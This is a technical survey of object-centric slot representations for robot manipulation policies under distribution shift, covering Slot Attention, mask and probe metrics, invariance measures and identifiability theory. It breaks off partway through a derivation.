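# Object-centric representations under distribution shift: stability, invariance and the robustness of learned policies

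## What object-centric representations are and which changes test them

An object-centric representation describes an image as a small set of vectors, called slots, ideally with one for each object and a separate one for the background. Object-centric models learn to produce slots from unlabelled images. Roboticists are interested in these models because most learned robot policies (networks that turn camera images into motor commands) work in scenes like those they trained on but get much worse when the lighting, background or objects change. Such a difference between training data and later data is called a distribution shift. A representation organised by objects should, at first glance, remain useful under many of these shifts.

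Suppose an arm has learned to pick up a red cube from a bare table. Somebody lays a patterned tablecloth, and the arm starts to miss, even though the cube's position and the correct motion are unchanged. In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure on a real arm. They trained two existing policies on 50 demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks, such as putting a pen in a drawer, and then swapped the tablecloth for patterns absent from the demonstrations. Over 80 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 38.8% to 13.8% for π0, a widely used general-purpose policy, and from 23.8% to 3.8% for GE-ACT, which builds on a video-prediction model. The drop can be smaller. In *RoboSnap*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a successor of π0, on ten tasks, and its average success rate fell from 32.7% to 25.7% when they changed the table's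 texture.

Ideally, the cloth occupies one slot and the cube another. A new cloth would then change only the cloth's slot, and a policy that relies on the cube's slot would behave as before. But the model may group the cube with part of the new pattern, or separate the cube correctly but describe it wrongly. Even if the description is accurate, the robot may fail because training made its actions depend on the cloth's slot as well.

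### Global, dense and slot features

The usual starting point is a pretrained vision network, the backbone, which cuts the image into patches and computes a feature vector for each. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of passing the backbone's output to a policy: a global feature, which is a single vector for the whole image; dense features, which keep one vector per patch, 196 in a typical setup; and a slot model, which passes on 10 vectors. They argue that a global feature blends the cube with everything around it, while dense features preserve location but the policy must still learn which patches belong together. They hypothesize that policies fail because training on only a few dozen demonstrations makes it easy to rely on the table's texture instead of the cube. Most robot experiments with slots set out to test this hypothesis.

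An older approach, called a disentangled code, keeps a single vector but gives each property its own part, such as one coordinate for colour and another for shape. This works for one object but becomes ambiguous with two, as Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) show in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If the code registers red, green, apple and pear, it does not specify which fruit has which colour, so the vector stays the same when the apple and the pear swap colours. Slots remove the ambiguity by storing each object's properties together. A slot can also be disentangled, with separate parts for colour and position, but most slot models do not enforce this.

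### How Slot Attention assigns patches

Most current models use Slot Attention, a module that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It takes $N$ patch features $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and returns $K$ slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$, where the designer chooses $K$. The slots start as random draws from one shared Gaussian, whose mean and spread the model learns, so no slot is initially reserved for one type of object, such as cubes or tables.

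A learned linear map $q$ turns each slot into a query. Two more maps, $k$ and $v$, turn each patch into a key and a value. The score of patch $i$ for slot $j$ is a scaled dot product, with $D$ the length of the vectors:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

A softmax over the slots converts the scores of each patch into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

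Take a patch on the cube's top face and only two slots, with scores 2 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first slot gets a weight of $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and the second gets 0.12. Each slot next collects a weighted mean of the patch values,

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}},$$

and a small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the old slot to produce the new one. Then the cycle repeats, three times in the original experiments. The first slot now contains more of the cube, so its query will tend to match the cube's patches better on the next pass. If the scores moved to 4 and 0, the weights would become 0.98 and 0.02. Locatello and colleagues saw roughly this in their trained models: after one pass a slot could still mix parts of several objects, and by the second pass the slots had begun to specialise.

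The softmax runs over slots so that each patch's weights sum to one across the slots and no part of the image is left out. If it ran over patches, as in ordinary attention, two slots could both attend to the cube while none attended to the table. Under distribution shift, the same rule assigns patches of an object absent from training to some slot, even if they match no slot well. Only the difference between scores matters, so a patch that matches both slots badly, with scores of −8 and −10, still gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The weights alone don't show whether a patch fitted its slot well or merely fitted the others worse. An unfamiliar object may get a spare slot, or it may share the cube's slot and corrupt the cube's description, a failure called slot merging that occurs in robot tests.

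The weighted mean also discards the share of patches assigned to each slot. In *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024) treat the weights of a patch as the probabilities that it belongs to each slot, and prove that no general formula can recover slot $j$'s share from $u_j$. They link this loss to poorer separation in scenes with more objects than the training scenes had, and propose replacing the mean with a scaled sum.

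For a policy, however, much of the appeal of slots is that they compress large regions. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, ran a slot model on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a red cube. The model compressed 196 patches into seven slots. In one scene, a single slot covered 122 patches, nearly all of them tabletop, while smaller slots covered the cube and the goal marker. A policy would receive one vector for that region instead of the 122 it would receive from dense features.

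### What makes a slot settle on an object

The training objective, rather than anything in the attention step, pushes slots to represent objects. In the early models, that objective was to reconstruct the image. Locatello and colleagues decode each slot separately into a colour image and a mask, use the masks to blend the images into one picture, and minimise the squared difference from the original pixels. Each slot has limited capacity, so reconstruction works better when a slot covers a region that can be described compactly. In rendered scenes of simple solids, that region is usually an object, and the method worked on these scenes even in greyscale. Locatello and colleagues correctly expected it to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

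The remedy that caught on was to change what the slots have to reconstruct. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), which introduced the model DINOSAUR, the target is the output of a frozen backbone, meaning a pretrained network that training leaves untouched. With $h$ for the backbone's patch features and $y$ for the decoder's attempt to rebuild them from the slots, the loss is

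$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2.$$

Such features vary little within an object, whatever its colours, so grouping by object is an efficient way to reproduce them. The experiments give good evidence that finding objects depends mainly on the reconstruction target. When the developers fed pretrained features into Slot Attention but kept pixels as the target, the masks came out as stripes. When they trained an ordinary encoder from scratch with those features as the target, it found objects about as well as the pretrained one.

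The developers also tried training the backbone further, and the slots stopped focusing on objects. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that reconstruction from slots needs a feature space that stays stable throughout training. The backbone is therefore usually frozen, which complicates any claim about robustness. A new tablecloth can easily change the backbone's features for the cube's patches, because these networks mix information from across the image before Slot Attention runs. The cube's slot will then probably change as well. Conversely, when a slot model is robust to a lighting change, this may be partly due to the backbone.

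Later models keep this core and vary the parts around it. In DINOSAUR, a Transformer decoder, which rebuilds the features jointly from all slots, tended to group related things in one slot, so two cubes might share one. A simpler decoder that handles each slot separately was better at distinguishing instances. For video, Chapin and colleagues pass the slots of one frame through a small network and use the result as the starting slots for the next frame, instead of drawing new ones at random. Two earlier video models also differ in what they learn to predict, which is optical flow for SAVi and depth for SAVi++, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

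### Invariance, equivariance, isolation and slot identity

"Stable" can mean several things here, and notation helps distinguish them. Let $S(x)$ be the list of slots for image $x$, one per row, and let $g(x)$ be the image after some change $g$ to the scene. When the starting slots are random, the order of the rows is arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output in the same way and has no other effect. Any comparison of two images' slots must therefore allow for a reordering $P$ of the rows.

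Invariance means that a change irrelevant to the task leaves the slots as they were, apart from their order:

$$S(g(x)) = P\,S(x)$$

Equivariance means that the slots change in step with the scene, by a consistent rule $\rho_g$ that mirrors the change. If the cube moves 10 cm to the left, the position code in its slot shifts by the matching amount:

$$S(g(x)) = P\,\rho_g(S(x))$$

Isolation concerns a change $g_j$ to a single object $j$. Every slot $k$ that holds something else should stay the same, where $\pi(k)$ is its place after reordering:

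$$S(g_j(x))_{\pi(k)} = S(x)_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ not holding } j$$

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) rightly treat isolation as a hypothesis to test. Slot Attention does not guarantee it, because changing one object changes how all the slots compete for its patches.

Slot identity applies to video and allows no reordering at all. If $b_t(k)$ is the object that slot $k$ holds in frame $t$, then

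$$b_{t+1}(k) = b_t(k).$$

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, so experimenters measure the discrepancy, or they score the masks and train small probes to predict object properties from the slots. They need to check what the slots contain because a model that returned the same slots for every image would pass the invariance and isolation tests perfectly but be useless to a robot.

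### Which changes a policy should ignore

A policy for picking up a red cube should ignore the tablecloth and the brightness of the lamp, but it must not ignore the cube's position. Whether it should ignore colour depends on the task. Repainting the cube makes no difference to the grasp, but if the instruction is "pick up the red cube" and a green one stands beside it, a representation that is invariant to colour lacks the information needed to tell which cube to pick up.

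*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a criterion. A change is visual if it alters the images the robot receives at the start, and behavioural if an expert would act differently because of it. Many changes are both, but a change that is only visual calls for the same action as before. The table applies this criterion to six classes of shift.

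| Class of shift | Example with the red cube | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of one object | The cube has a new colour or texture | The same grasp, unless the instruction names the colour |
| Whole-scene appearance | A new tablecloth, a dimmer lamp | The same grasp |
| Number of objects | Five more blocks on the table | The same grasp, or a detour if they stand in the way |
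| New combinations | Red cubes and blue balls in training, now a red ball | Use familiar properties in an unfamiliar pairing |
| Geometry | The cube has moved or grown; the camera or the arm starts elsewhere | Usually a different motion |
| Dynamics | The cube is heavier or more slippery | A different grip, though the first image looks the same |

A new camera viewpoint is an awkward test. Gao and colleagues count it as purely visual because the arm's correct path through the room stays the same. But every object moves in the image, so slots that record image positions should change, and the policy then has to correct for that change. Changes in dynamics are awkward for a different reason, because no description of the first image, object-centric or not, can show how much the cube weighs.

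The classes describe what changed in the scene, which may not resemble the error it causes. In the tests behind *RoboLight* (2026), a dataset of robot manipulation under controlled lighting, most failures under new lighting came from misjudging the object's position. The gripper missed the object, and the robot continued to the stacking step without it.

Current policies, nearly all of them without slots, handle some of these classes better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested six shifts separately on their real robot. Success fell from a baseline of 32.7% to 29.0% with different background objects, 26.3% under new lighting, 16.7% when they moved the objects by up to 10 cm, 13.3% with a moved camera, and 5.7% when the arm started from a different position. The ordering is similar in simulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) extends LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, with seven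 kinds of perturbation: camera, robot starting state, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and layout. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a recent policy succeeded on 98.3% of the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants and 93.3% of the background variants, but on 69.7% of the camera variants and 66.0% of those that changed the robot's starting state. Overall scores don't show these differences between perturbations. For example, a different policy, in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and, with no further training, 80.03% across the 10,030 perturbed ones.

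The tablecloth results of Lou and colleagues suggest that changes in appearance can still cause problems, at least for real robots trained on few demonstrations. The case for slots is mostly about appearance and clutter, but several recent policies lose more performance when geometry changes. A new tablecloth is therefore a real test of a slot model, but often an easier one than a change in geometry.

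## How stability and invariance are measured

A new tablecloth can degrade the cube's mask, the content of its slot, or only the robot's success at the task, and each effect needs its own measure. Most papers on slot models evaluate only the masks. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) criticises this practice.

### Scores for masks

Take an image of six pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 show a cube, 3 and 4 a ball, 5 and 6 the table. A model puts 1, 2 and 3 in one slot, 4 in a second, and 5 and 6 in a third. The Rand index compares this grouping with the true one over all 15 pairs of pixels. Model and truth agree that two pairs belong together (1–2 and 5–6) and that ten belong apart. They disagree about 1–3 and 2–3, which the model wrongly joins, and 3–4, which it wrongly separates. The index is the share of agreement:

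$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{2+10}{15} = 0.8$$

That is a flattering score for a model that has cut the ball in half. Most pairs here belong apart, so even a random grouping would agree with the truth fairly often. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let $t$ be the number of pairs that model and truth both join, $a$ the number that the truth joins, $b$ the number that the model joins, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The definition that Dittadi and colleagues use comes to

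$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{t - ab/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - ab/N}.$$

A perfect grouping scores 1, random groupings average 0, and scores can be negative. Here $t=2$, $a=3$, $b=4$ and $N=15$, which gives $1.2/2.7 \approx 0.44$.

FG-ARI applies the same formula only to the pixels of true objects. Without the table pixels, $t=1$, $a=2$, $b=3$ and $N=6$, and the score drops to 0. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes each true object's highest intersection over union with any slot mask and averages these values over objects. Intersection over union is the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number covered by at least one of them. The cube's best overlap is 2/3 and the ball's is 1/2, so mBO is 0.58. mIoU is stricter because it assigns slots to objects one to one, so a single slot cannot count as the best match for two objects.

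The table compares this grouping with three others, counting the cube and the ball as the objects for mBO.

| Pixels in each slot | ARI | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 / 3 4 / 5 6 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 2 3 / 4 / 5 6 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 1 2 5 / 3 4 6 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

With the grouping 1 2 5 / 3 4 6, each object's slot includes a table pixel, but FG-ARI is still perfect because it ignores table pixels. A policy that took the cube's position from such a slot might well aim to one side of the cube. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), which introduces a slot model for video, gives a more extreme constructed case in which one slot covers the whole image and scores 1.0 on FG-ARI but 0.147 on mBO. By the formula, such a slot can get a perfect FG-ARI only when the image contains a single foreground object, but a scene with one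 cube on a table is not unusual in robotics. With two objects, as in the last row, a slot that covers the whole image scores 0.

Object size also distorts ARI scores, as *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) points out. The number of pixel pairs grows roughly with the square of an object's area. A 40-by-40-pixel box contains about 1.28 million pairs and a 10-by-10-pixel cube contains 4,950, so the box counts about 258 times as much, even if the task is to pick up the cube. mBO gives both objects equal weight.

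FG-ARI also doesn't distinguish merging objects from splitting them. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) therefore adds a precision version, which falls when slots merge objects, and a recall version, which falls when slots split them. All three scores varied with the number of slots. If two models have different numbers of slots, that difference may explain part of any gap between their scores.

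These disagreements occur in practice. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) tests a training technique that raised ARI, mBO and mIoU on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, but lowered FG-ARI. The technique's effect also varied with the random seed. On MOVi-C, a set of synthetic videos of scanned objects, it raised ARI by 16.3 points with one seed and lowered it by 16.7 and 18.2 points with two others. With variation that large, a ten-point drop under new lighting would be hard to interpret if it were measured on only one trained model.

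For video, *TSA* (2026) pools the pixels of all frames into one clustering problem before computing FG-ARI, so the score depends on whether each object keeps its slot as well as on whether objects are separated. If a model perfectly separates a two-pixel cube and a two-pixel ball in each of two frames but swaps their slots in the second, each frame scores 1 on its own. The pooled score is $-1/6$, because each slot contains the cube from one frame and the ball from the other.

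Video versions of mBO vary more between papers. The version in *Dual-State Slot Attention* does not require a slot to keep the same object from frame to frame, so it does not penalize swaps. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) instead chose video variants of both scores because consistent identity matters more to a planner than sharp masks in single frames. Two measures borrowed from object tracking, HOTA and IDF1, test identity more directly by comparing each slot's track over time with the objects' true tracks.

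### Probes for content

To find out what a slot contains, experimenters freeze the slot model and train a small network, called a probe, to predict properties such as colour and position from each slot. Dittadi and colleagues used probes ranging from a linear map to networks with three hidden layers, and trained them on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. The same probe processes every slot, so experimenters have to decide which prediction belongs to which object.

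Slots are usually matched to objects with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total mismatch score. Suppose the cube scores 0.1 with slot 1 and 0.3 with slot 2, while the ball scores 0.2 with slot 1 and 0.9 with slot 2. Giving the cube its best match, slot 1, leaves the ball with slot 2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead matches the cube to slot 2 and the ball to slot 1, for a total of 0.5. The score can be the mismatch between masks or the probe's prediction error. Using prediction error gives more favorable results, because the algorithm then picks the pairing on which the probe performs best.

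Probe scores need a baseline for comparison. Dittadi and colleagues use the best constant guess, which is the average for a numerical property and the most common class for a categorical one. If eight colours are equally common, this baseline is 12.5% accurate. For positions, they report $R^2$, the share of variance that the probe explains, on which the baseline scores 0.

On richer tests, a model can score surprisingly well without any information from the slots. Singh and colleagues connected slot models to a language model and asked it questions about photographs. On GQA, a standard question set, the language model answered 38.2% correctly when it received random noise in place of slots. It answered 49.7% correctly with slots from DINOSAUR and 57.8% with 196 patch features from DINOv2, a pretrained backbone. The score with slots is therefore 86% of the score with DINOv2 features, but the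 gain over noise is 59% as large.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, by reading the cube's colour from the ball's slot. Two older scores address this:

- *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) matches each object to its most predictive slot and then checks how well that slot predicts some other object. A good model scores high on the match and low on the leak. If properties are correlated in the data, though, a leak appears even in a perfect model: where red cubes always come with blue balls, the cube's slot predicts the ball's colour without containing it.
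- *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) trains linear probes on all slots together and records how much each slot contributes to locating each object. Compactness is high when few slots encode an object, and modularity is high when a slot encodes few objects.

Singh and colleagues assess masks and content with a single score. They find the slots that most influenced each answer and multiply the answer's correctness (1 or 0) by the overlap between those slots' masks and the objects the question is about. With the smaller of two language models, their best model answered 67.6% of the questions in this test correctly but scored 13.9% on the combined measure. Many correct answers evidently relied on slots that covered the relevant objects poorly.

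### Old and retrained probes

After a distribution shift, a probe can be used in two ways. Keeping the probe that was trained on the original images tests the encoder and the readout together, because a fixed policy would also receive the shifted slots without retraining. Training a new probe on slots from the shifted images shows whether the slots still contain the information.

Suppose a probe trained in the original lighting names the cube's colour correctly 95% of the time there, but only 50% of the time under a coloured lamp. If a probe retrained under the lamp reaches 93%, the slot still contains the colour but encodes it differently, and a little further training might restore a policy's performance. If the retrained probe also stays near 50%, the slot model or its backbone has probably lost the information, although a larger probe might still find it.

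When Dittadi and colleagues altered a single object, they excluded it from the probe's training, so even the retrained probes learned only from the unaltered objects in the altered scenes. These probes could not learn how the slots encode an object with a strange texture, so their failure on such an object is weak evidence that the slots have lost the information. For changes to the whole scene, the new probes trained on every object, and the test is the one described above.

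### Comparing slots before and after a change

The definition of invariance suggests a simpler measurement. Run the model on an image $x$ and on its changed version $g(x)$, pair up the slots with the assignment $\pi$ that makes them most alike, and report the average distance that remains:

$$d = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert S(g(x))_{\pi(k)} - S(x)_k \big\rVert$$

To test isolation, one would leave out the slot of the altered object.

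No study of slot models under distribution shift seems to report this number. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) pairs slots before and after a change to one object, but uses the pairs to train the model. *Dual-State Slot Attention* reports how much slots vary over time, but in videos where the objects themselves move. *GeoCo-SAVi* (2026) gives its slots explicit codes for position and scale. Its test holds both codes fixed, substitutes the appearances of 1,024 different objects, and measures how much the size of the decoded object varies. This checks whether appearance leaks into geometry within a slot, but doesn't measure how a new tablecloth affects the encoder.

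The distance measure would still need to be chosen carefully, because it can affect the result. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) found lower invariance with Euclidean distance than with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. If new lighting changed a slot from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine similarity would be 1 and the Euclidean distance 5. Cosine similarity is the preferred measure in the paper, but a policy takes the whole vector as input, and its output may well depend on the vector's length.

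Repeated runs also differ when the starting slots are random. *Cycle Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may divide a car into body and wheels on one pass and into windshield, hood and the rest on another. A fair report would therefore compare $d$ with the distance between two runs on the same image, and with the distance between slots for different objects.

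The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a test of equivariance by Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*. They ask whether the same change of property always moves a slot in the same direction. Each trial uses four images. The first two are identical except that one object turns, say, from red to blue. The other two show the same change of colour in an object that differs in some other respect, perhaps a cylinder instead of a cube. Subtracting the altered object's slots within each pair gives two difference vectors:

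$$\delta = s_2 - s_1, \qquad \delta' = s_4 - s_3$$

If colour has a consistent direction in slot space, the cosine between $\delta$ and $\delta'$ should be near 1. For comparison, the cosine is also computed between differences caused by changing different properties.

| Images and slot model | Same change | Different properties |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy, Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Hard, Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
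| CLEVR-Tex, Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C, CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The effect is clear on the three CLEVR sets, which contain rendered solids, with realistic textures in CLEVR-Tex. Adding a difference vector to another object's slot changed that object's colour or shape in the decoded picture. But the effect is only partial, since a cosine of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees. Most of the effect disappears on the more realistic MOVi-C. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to poor separation of the objects.

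This test only partly measures stability under shift. The cosine ignores the size of the change, the test does not examine the slots of the unaltered objects, and the accompanying model does not explicitly include lighting or background.

### Stability without information

A model that returns the same vector for every slot of every image has $d = 0$ under any change, but a probe on those slots can do no better than the best constant prediction. A stability score therefore means little without a measure of how informative the slots are, preferably on the same images.

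Milder versions of this failure occur in real training. Zhao and colleagues ran a video model forwards and backwards through each clip and penalised any difference between the two sets of slots. On MOVi-C, this cut FG-ARI from 67.4 to 46.6 and mBO from 29.2 to 20.5. They attribute the drop to the penalty pulling slots towards an average of several valid ways to divide the scene, which blurs the features that distinguish objects. When they instead required both passes to reconstruct the same features, FG-ARI stayed at 67.4 and mBO rose to 32.9. On real YouTube videos, the penalty lowered each score by less than one point.

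*Dual-State Slot Attention* contains a similar case. Its model keeps a separate vector for each object's identity over time, and one training loss ties that vector to the object's appearance. Removing this loss raised video ARI from 68.6 to 74.4 but lowered mBO from 28.9 to 19.2, so comparing the models by ARI alone would have favored the worse one.

### Success rates

For a robot, the final measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which it completes the task. Which of two policies looks more robust to a shift can depend on whether the drop in success is measured in percentage points or relative to the original rate. Suppose policy A falls from 80% to 60% and policy B from 40% to 25%. B looks more robust in percentage points, since it loses 15 and A loses 20, but A looks more robust in relative terms, since it loses a quarter of its success and B loses three eighths.

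Chance matters as well. If random motions solve this task 20% of the time, the useful quantity is the share of above-chance success that remains:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{p_{\text{shift}} - p_{\text{random}}}{p_{\text{train}} - p_{\text{random}}}$$

A retains $40/60 \approx 67\%$ and B retains $5/20 = 25\%$. B lost less in absolute terms, but it has almost stopped working. The correction hardly matters in the pushing task of Nazirjonov and colleagues, where the random floor is only 2%, but it can change the conclusion on easy tasks. Papers should report the floor and the raw rates for both conditions so that readers can compute any of these measures.

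Success rates measured over few trials are noisy. A success rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 7 percentage points for a 60% rate over 50 trials. The 25-point drop that Lou and colleagues measured with new tablecloths is nearly four standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but many differences between robot policies are smaller.

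### Whether mask scores predict useful content

Robot trials are expensive and probes need labelled properties, so a score that is easier to obtain would be a useful substitute. Dittadi and colleagues trained 200 object-centric models and 50 ordinary autoencoders, which compress the image into a single vector, on five sets of synthetic scenes. They then ranked the object-centric models by each such score and by probe performance, and compared the rankings.

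ARI computed on foreground pixels only (FG-ARI) correlated strongly with probe performance for every property in every dataset that had property labels. Reconstruction error, which needs no true masks, also predicted probe performance, though generally less well. Two other mask scores, segmentation covering and its unweighted mean, gave inconsistent results across datasets. The unweighted mean averages each true object's best overlap with any predicted mask, which is the formula for mBO. On this evidence, FG-ARI is a better guide than mBO to a representation's content, even though it ignores the background.

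Singh and colleagues, who used real photographs, are more sceptical. They compared four models that share the DINOv2 backbone. FT-DINOSAUR, which trains the backbone further, had the best masks, with a mask overlap (mBO) of 36.1 against 28.4 for the version with a frozen backbone. Yet it led to fewer correct answers on the VQAv2 question set (61.0% against 63.8%). The rank correlation between mask overlap and accuracy across the four models was −0.2, which means little with so few models. For a group of eight models, they report weak positive correlations of 0.35 and 0.50, depending on the language model, but the values in their table give about −0.26 and −0.29. With only eight models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

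The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues tested overlap scores, which also gave inconsistent results in the older study, but did not test FG-ARI. Their models also differ in how they were trained, so mask quality is only one of several things that could affect the answers. Nazirjonov and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing checkpoints of a single slot model, and found that planning success rose with both FG-ARI and mBO. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue against judging these models by how well they separate objects.

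## What theory guarantees about unseen scenes

The scores in the previous section describe how a model behaves on scenes already collected. A theorem could also cover new scenes, and a robot will meet many of these. The relevant theorems, on identifiability, give conditions under which any model that perfectly reproduces its unlabelled training images must have recovered the true objects.

"Recovered" here means that the slots may come in any order. A slot may also re-encode its object, for instance by storing a height of 0.5 as 0.25, as long as the stored value determines the true one.

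### Why images alone do not settle the code

Let $z$ be the list of true properties in a scene and $f$ the generator, the function that turns them into an image $x = f(z)$. Take any invertible map $v$, and define new properties $\tilde z = v^{-1}(z)$ and a new generator $\tilde f = f \circ v$. Then

$$\tilde f(\tilde z) = f(v(v^{-1}(z))) = f(z) = x,$$

so both descriptions produce exactly the same images, however strange the new properties are.

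Many methods for learning disentangled codes try to rule out strange descriptions by requiring the properties to be statistically independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is not enough. Suppose a cube's height $z_1$ and hue $z_2$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. The mixtures

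$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent standard normals, but a change of hue alone now alters both numbers. A learner that sees only images has no reason to prefer $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(u_1, u_2)$. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent properties with a probability density. There are always infinitely many scrambled versions with the same distribution, in which every new coordinate depends on every old one.

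Unsupervised disentanglement therefore needs assumptions about both the model and the data. Experiments in the same paper suggest that the assumptions built into the methods of the time were not good enough. Across more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven data sets, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

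### Assumptions about how objects produce pixels

Theorems about slots avoid the impossibility result by restricting the generator. The first, in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, describes a scene of $K$ objects by vectors $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of equal dimension. It assumes that the generator is a diffeomorphism, meaning that it is smooth, maps different scenes to different images, and has a smooth inverse. It then adds two conditions.

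Compositionality requires each pixel to depend locally on at most one object. For pixel $n$ and two different objects $k$ and $j$,

$$\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}(z) = 0.$$

"Locally" means that the same pixel may show the cube in one image and the table in another.

Irreducibility prevents two things from counting as one object. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in a set $S$ with respect to the properties. However one splits an object's pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$, the groups must share information:

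$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1\cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}$$

If a cube has two properties, height and hue, and both affect its left and right halves, then each half has rank 2. The whole cube also has rank 2, which is less than 4, the sum of the halves' ranks. If the cube and a nearby ball with two properties of its own are treated as a single object, the cube's pixels have rank 2, the ball's have rank 2, and together they have rank 4. The condition fails, as it should, because the combined rank equals the sum of the parts' ranks.

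If the generator meets both conditions, then any smooth, invertible model with a compositional decoder achieves slot identifiability. Each of its slots $\hat z_j$ contains exactly one true object,

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k),$$

where $h_k$ is a smooth, invertible re-encoding. The proof rests on limited capacity, because the model has exactly as many numbers available as the scene has properties. Suppose one slot drew pixels of both the cube and the ball. If it contained everything needed for those pixels, too few numbers would remain for the rest of the scene. If it did not, some pixel would depend on a second slot, which compositionality forbids.

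The accompanying experiments trained 180 small models on synthetic data, some with a penalty called the compositional contrast. This penalty multiplies each pixel's sensitivities to every pair of slots and adds up the products. Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the objects, even when the objects' properties were correlated. Slot Attention and two other models showed a similar trend on images of simple sprites. However, their slots had 16 numbers for objects with five properties, so the capacity argument does not hold for them, and the slots contained some information about other objects. The decoder presumably ignored this information, but a policy that reads the whole slot might use it.

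This theorem also requires every combination of objects and properties to be possible in training, so it doesn't yet cover unseen scenes.

### From seen pairs to unseen pairs

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, dropped that requirement. Their training set only has to be slot-supported: every object appears in every state it can take, though not in every combination with the others. With $\mathcal Z_k$ for all states of object $k$ and $\mathcal Z_k^S$ for those that occur in training, the condition is

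$$\mathcal Z_k^S = \mathcal Z_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The simplest case has two objects in separate columns of the image, each described only by its height. The heights, $a$ and $b$, range from 0 to 1. Suppose the training images contain only nearly equal heights, with $|a-b|\le 0.1$. Each object still appears at every height, but training covers only 19% of the possible pairs. At test time the model has to handle every pair.

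The first of three theorems extends slot identifiability to such a training set if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every scene on the straight line between any two of its scenes. The band of nearly tied heights is convex. Without any such condition, slot 1 might contain the left object in one part of the training set and the right object in another. In the example, the theorem gives one slot with $h_1(a)$ and another with $h_2(b)$, but only for pairs inside the band.

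The second theorem extends the decoder to all pairs. It requires an additive decoder, which draws a separate image from each slot and sums them:

$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(\hat z_k)$$

The true image also has this form, because a compositional generator that is smooth enough is always additive. Write it as $A(a)+B(b)$. Perfect reconstruction in training then means

$$\varphi_1(h_1(a)) + \varphi_2(h_2(b)) = A(a) + B(b) \quad \text{whenever } |a-b|\le 0.1.$$

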